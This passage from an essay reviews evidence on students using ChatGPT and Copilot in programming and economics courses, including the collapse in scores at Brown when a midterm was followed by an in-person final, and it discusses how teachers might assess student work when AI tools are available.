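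But Lepp and Kaimre are not beginners, and a student who knows nothing about a topic may ask poor questions or accept an obviously wrong answer. Shoufan (2023) tested this with computer engineering students in *Can Students without Prior Knowledge Use ChatGPT to Answer Test Questions?* Between 41 and 56 of them used ChatGPT to answer old test questions before studying the topics. Shoufan compared their scores with those of 24 to 61 students from earlier terms, who had answered the same questions in a quiz or exam after studying the topics.

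Overall, the ChatGPT group did slightly worse, with an effect size of −0.16. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, −0.16 puts the average student with ChatGPT at about the 44th percentile of the students who had studied. The results varied enormously between questions:

| | Effect size | Place of the average ChatGPT user among students who had studied |
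|---|---|---|
| Worst result | −2.55 | below the 1st percentile |
| Overall | −0.16 | 44th percentile |
| Best result | 1.23 | 89th percentile |

The group did best on conceptual questions and on analysing code. It struggled to complete partly written programs and to answer questions with images, and its results for writing code were inconsistent.

Shoufan concludes that students without enough background to judge ChatGPT's answers should not rely on it yet, which was sensible advice for learners in 2023. The same result is alarming for examiners, because students using ChatGPT on a topic they had not studied came close to matching earlier students who had studied it. The ChatGPT users were not complete novices, since they were already studying computer engineering, and the earlier students may have been under more pressure. But chatbots have improved a great deal since 2023 and can now read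 images, so the gap has probably closed or reversed.

In March 2026, the economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 welfare economics students at Brown University a take-home, closed-book midterm. Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, reports that they averaged 96%, although the exam was harder than usual and earlier averages had been between 65% and 80%. Forty students got full marks. Many used the same convoluted proof that ChatGPT gave for a problem with a simple solution. Serrano then held the final in person, and the average was 48%, the lowest in the course's history. Nineteen of the 59 students who took it failed.

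Only 59 of the original 86 took the final because 27 had left. Gioino writes that all 27 dropped the course, while The Decoder counts 18 who dropped it and nine who missed the exam. Departures can distort an average, but here they can't explain the fall. Of the 27 students who left, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm, compared with 18 of the 59 who stayed. If the other five who left averaged 90, the midterm average of those who stayed was

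(86 × 96 − 22 × 100 − 5 × 90) / 59 ≈ 95

The same students averaged about 95% on the midterm and 48% on the final. According to Tom's Hardware, three scored zero on the final, but excluding them would raise the average to only about 51%. Just two of the 59 scored within 10% of their midterm mark.

It is harder to say how much of the fall came from AI. The two exams had different questions, and a final often covers more material. The Brown Daily Herald reports that students who often studied together handed in identical midterms, so some of the cheating was collaboration. The class may also have been unusual. Jewish World Review reports that enrolment was about three times normal, and that Serrano wonders whether the promise of take-home exams attracted students. Serrano had chosen that format because many students were still traumatized by a shooting on campus in December, and that trauma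 may have made a classroom exam harder for some of them.

Welfare economics exams also differ from programming exams because they require proofs, and students have no autograder to show them that an answer is wrong. The Brown results are therefore weak evidence about how much a model would add to a programming mark, but much stronger evidence that a nearly perfect score on an unsupervised exam may be a very poor measure of what a student can do alone.

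### What happens to students who learn with AI

Model rankings can't show whether students learn more or less when they use a model, because that takes data on the students. Vadaparty and colleagues redesigned a first programming course at a large American university around GitHub Copilot, which students used from the first week. The course put less emphasis on writing code from scratch and more on reading code, testing it and dividing large problems into smaller ones.

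The supervised final exam included seven questions that researchers had earlier given to introductory students in several countries. The Copilot students scored about the same as the international averages (most questions had 535 responses). They did 11% better than the international average on the one question that asked them to describe in plain English what a piece of code was for. Vadaparty and colleagues suggest that writing prompts and checking the results may have been good practice for this.

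All seven questions were about reading code, so the comparison can't show whether these students could write it as well as earlier ones. The final had a part on writing code without Copilot, but it counted for less than 4% of the total grade (15% of an exam worth 25%), and there are no international averages for it. The university's students may also be stronger or weaker than average to begin with.

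In a survey at the end of the course, 80 of 315 students felt they relied on Copilot too much, and 44 thought it had made it harder to learn the basics. One wrote, "I struggle to code without Copilot." Others had started to limit their use, for example by trying a problem on their own first.

Lepp and Kaimre surveyed 231 students on the Tartu course and found that those who used chatbots more often tended to get lower results. The simplest explanation is that the chatbots did work the students would have learned from. But students who are already struggling have more reason to ask for help, which alone would produce the same pattern. Comparing students who had similar marks before they started using chatbots would help separate the two explanations.

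A study from central China followed more than 26,000 students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. The Decoder reports that homework scores were 18% higher six months after students began using AI, and the time they spent on homework fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Their exam scores were 20% lower. This is better evidence of harm than a single survey because the fall began after students started using AI. But the students chose when to start, and some may have done so because the work was getting too hard. The study was also not about programming.

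### What teachers want to assess

Vadaparty and colleagues cite interviews in which programming teachers were split between banning AI tools and embracing them. Those who wanted a ban feared that students would lose the fundamentals. The others wanted to prepare students for their jobs and reach more advanced material sooner.

One reason to keep code writing as a goal is what it teaches. A student who writes a loop has to track what each variable contains at each step, and may need that skill to notice when a model's loop is wrong. Later courses may also assume that students can write code. Even Vadaparty and colleagues, who favour embracing AI, based roughly half of the course grade on exam questions that students answered without it. They leave open how much code beginners should still write from scratch, and whether beginners should write more of it early in the course and let the model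 write it later.

Other teachers can point out that the traditional first course was built around writing small programs, which models now do easily. *The Robots are Here* notes that decades of research support giving beginners many such exercises, checked by software, but that this approach may have become obsolete. If graduates will mostly direct and check a model's work, it makes sense to give more marks for reading, explaining, testing and debugging code.

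Changing the questions does not make an unsupervised exam safe, however, because someone still has to make sure that students do their own work. Shoufan's students did best with ChatGPT on conceptual questions and code analysis, which are the kinds of question this camp prefers. Fowler and colleagues mention an older problem with tracing questions, which is that a student with a computer can copy the code and run it.

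Oral questioning is one way to do that without giving up homework. A teacher could ask the student who submitted `count_odd` what would happen if `return count` were indented further, or how to count the even numbers instead. A student who wrote the function, or at least studied it, should be able to answer both within a minute or two. But at ten minutes each, interviewing 300 students would take 50 hours for a single assignment, and several interviewers would have to agree on what counts as a good answer. Questioning a random sample of students would take less time but leave most of the homework unchecked.

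Some teachers have changed how much homework counts towards the grade. Serrano will no longer count weekly homework, and another Brown economist, Bobby Pakzad-Hurson, has reduced its share after seeing perfect homework from students who did poorly on tests. This removes most of the reward for submitting a model's work. It also gives students less reason to do the homework, which is where they get most of their practice in programming.
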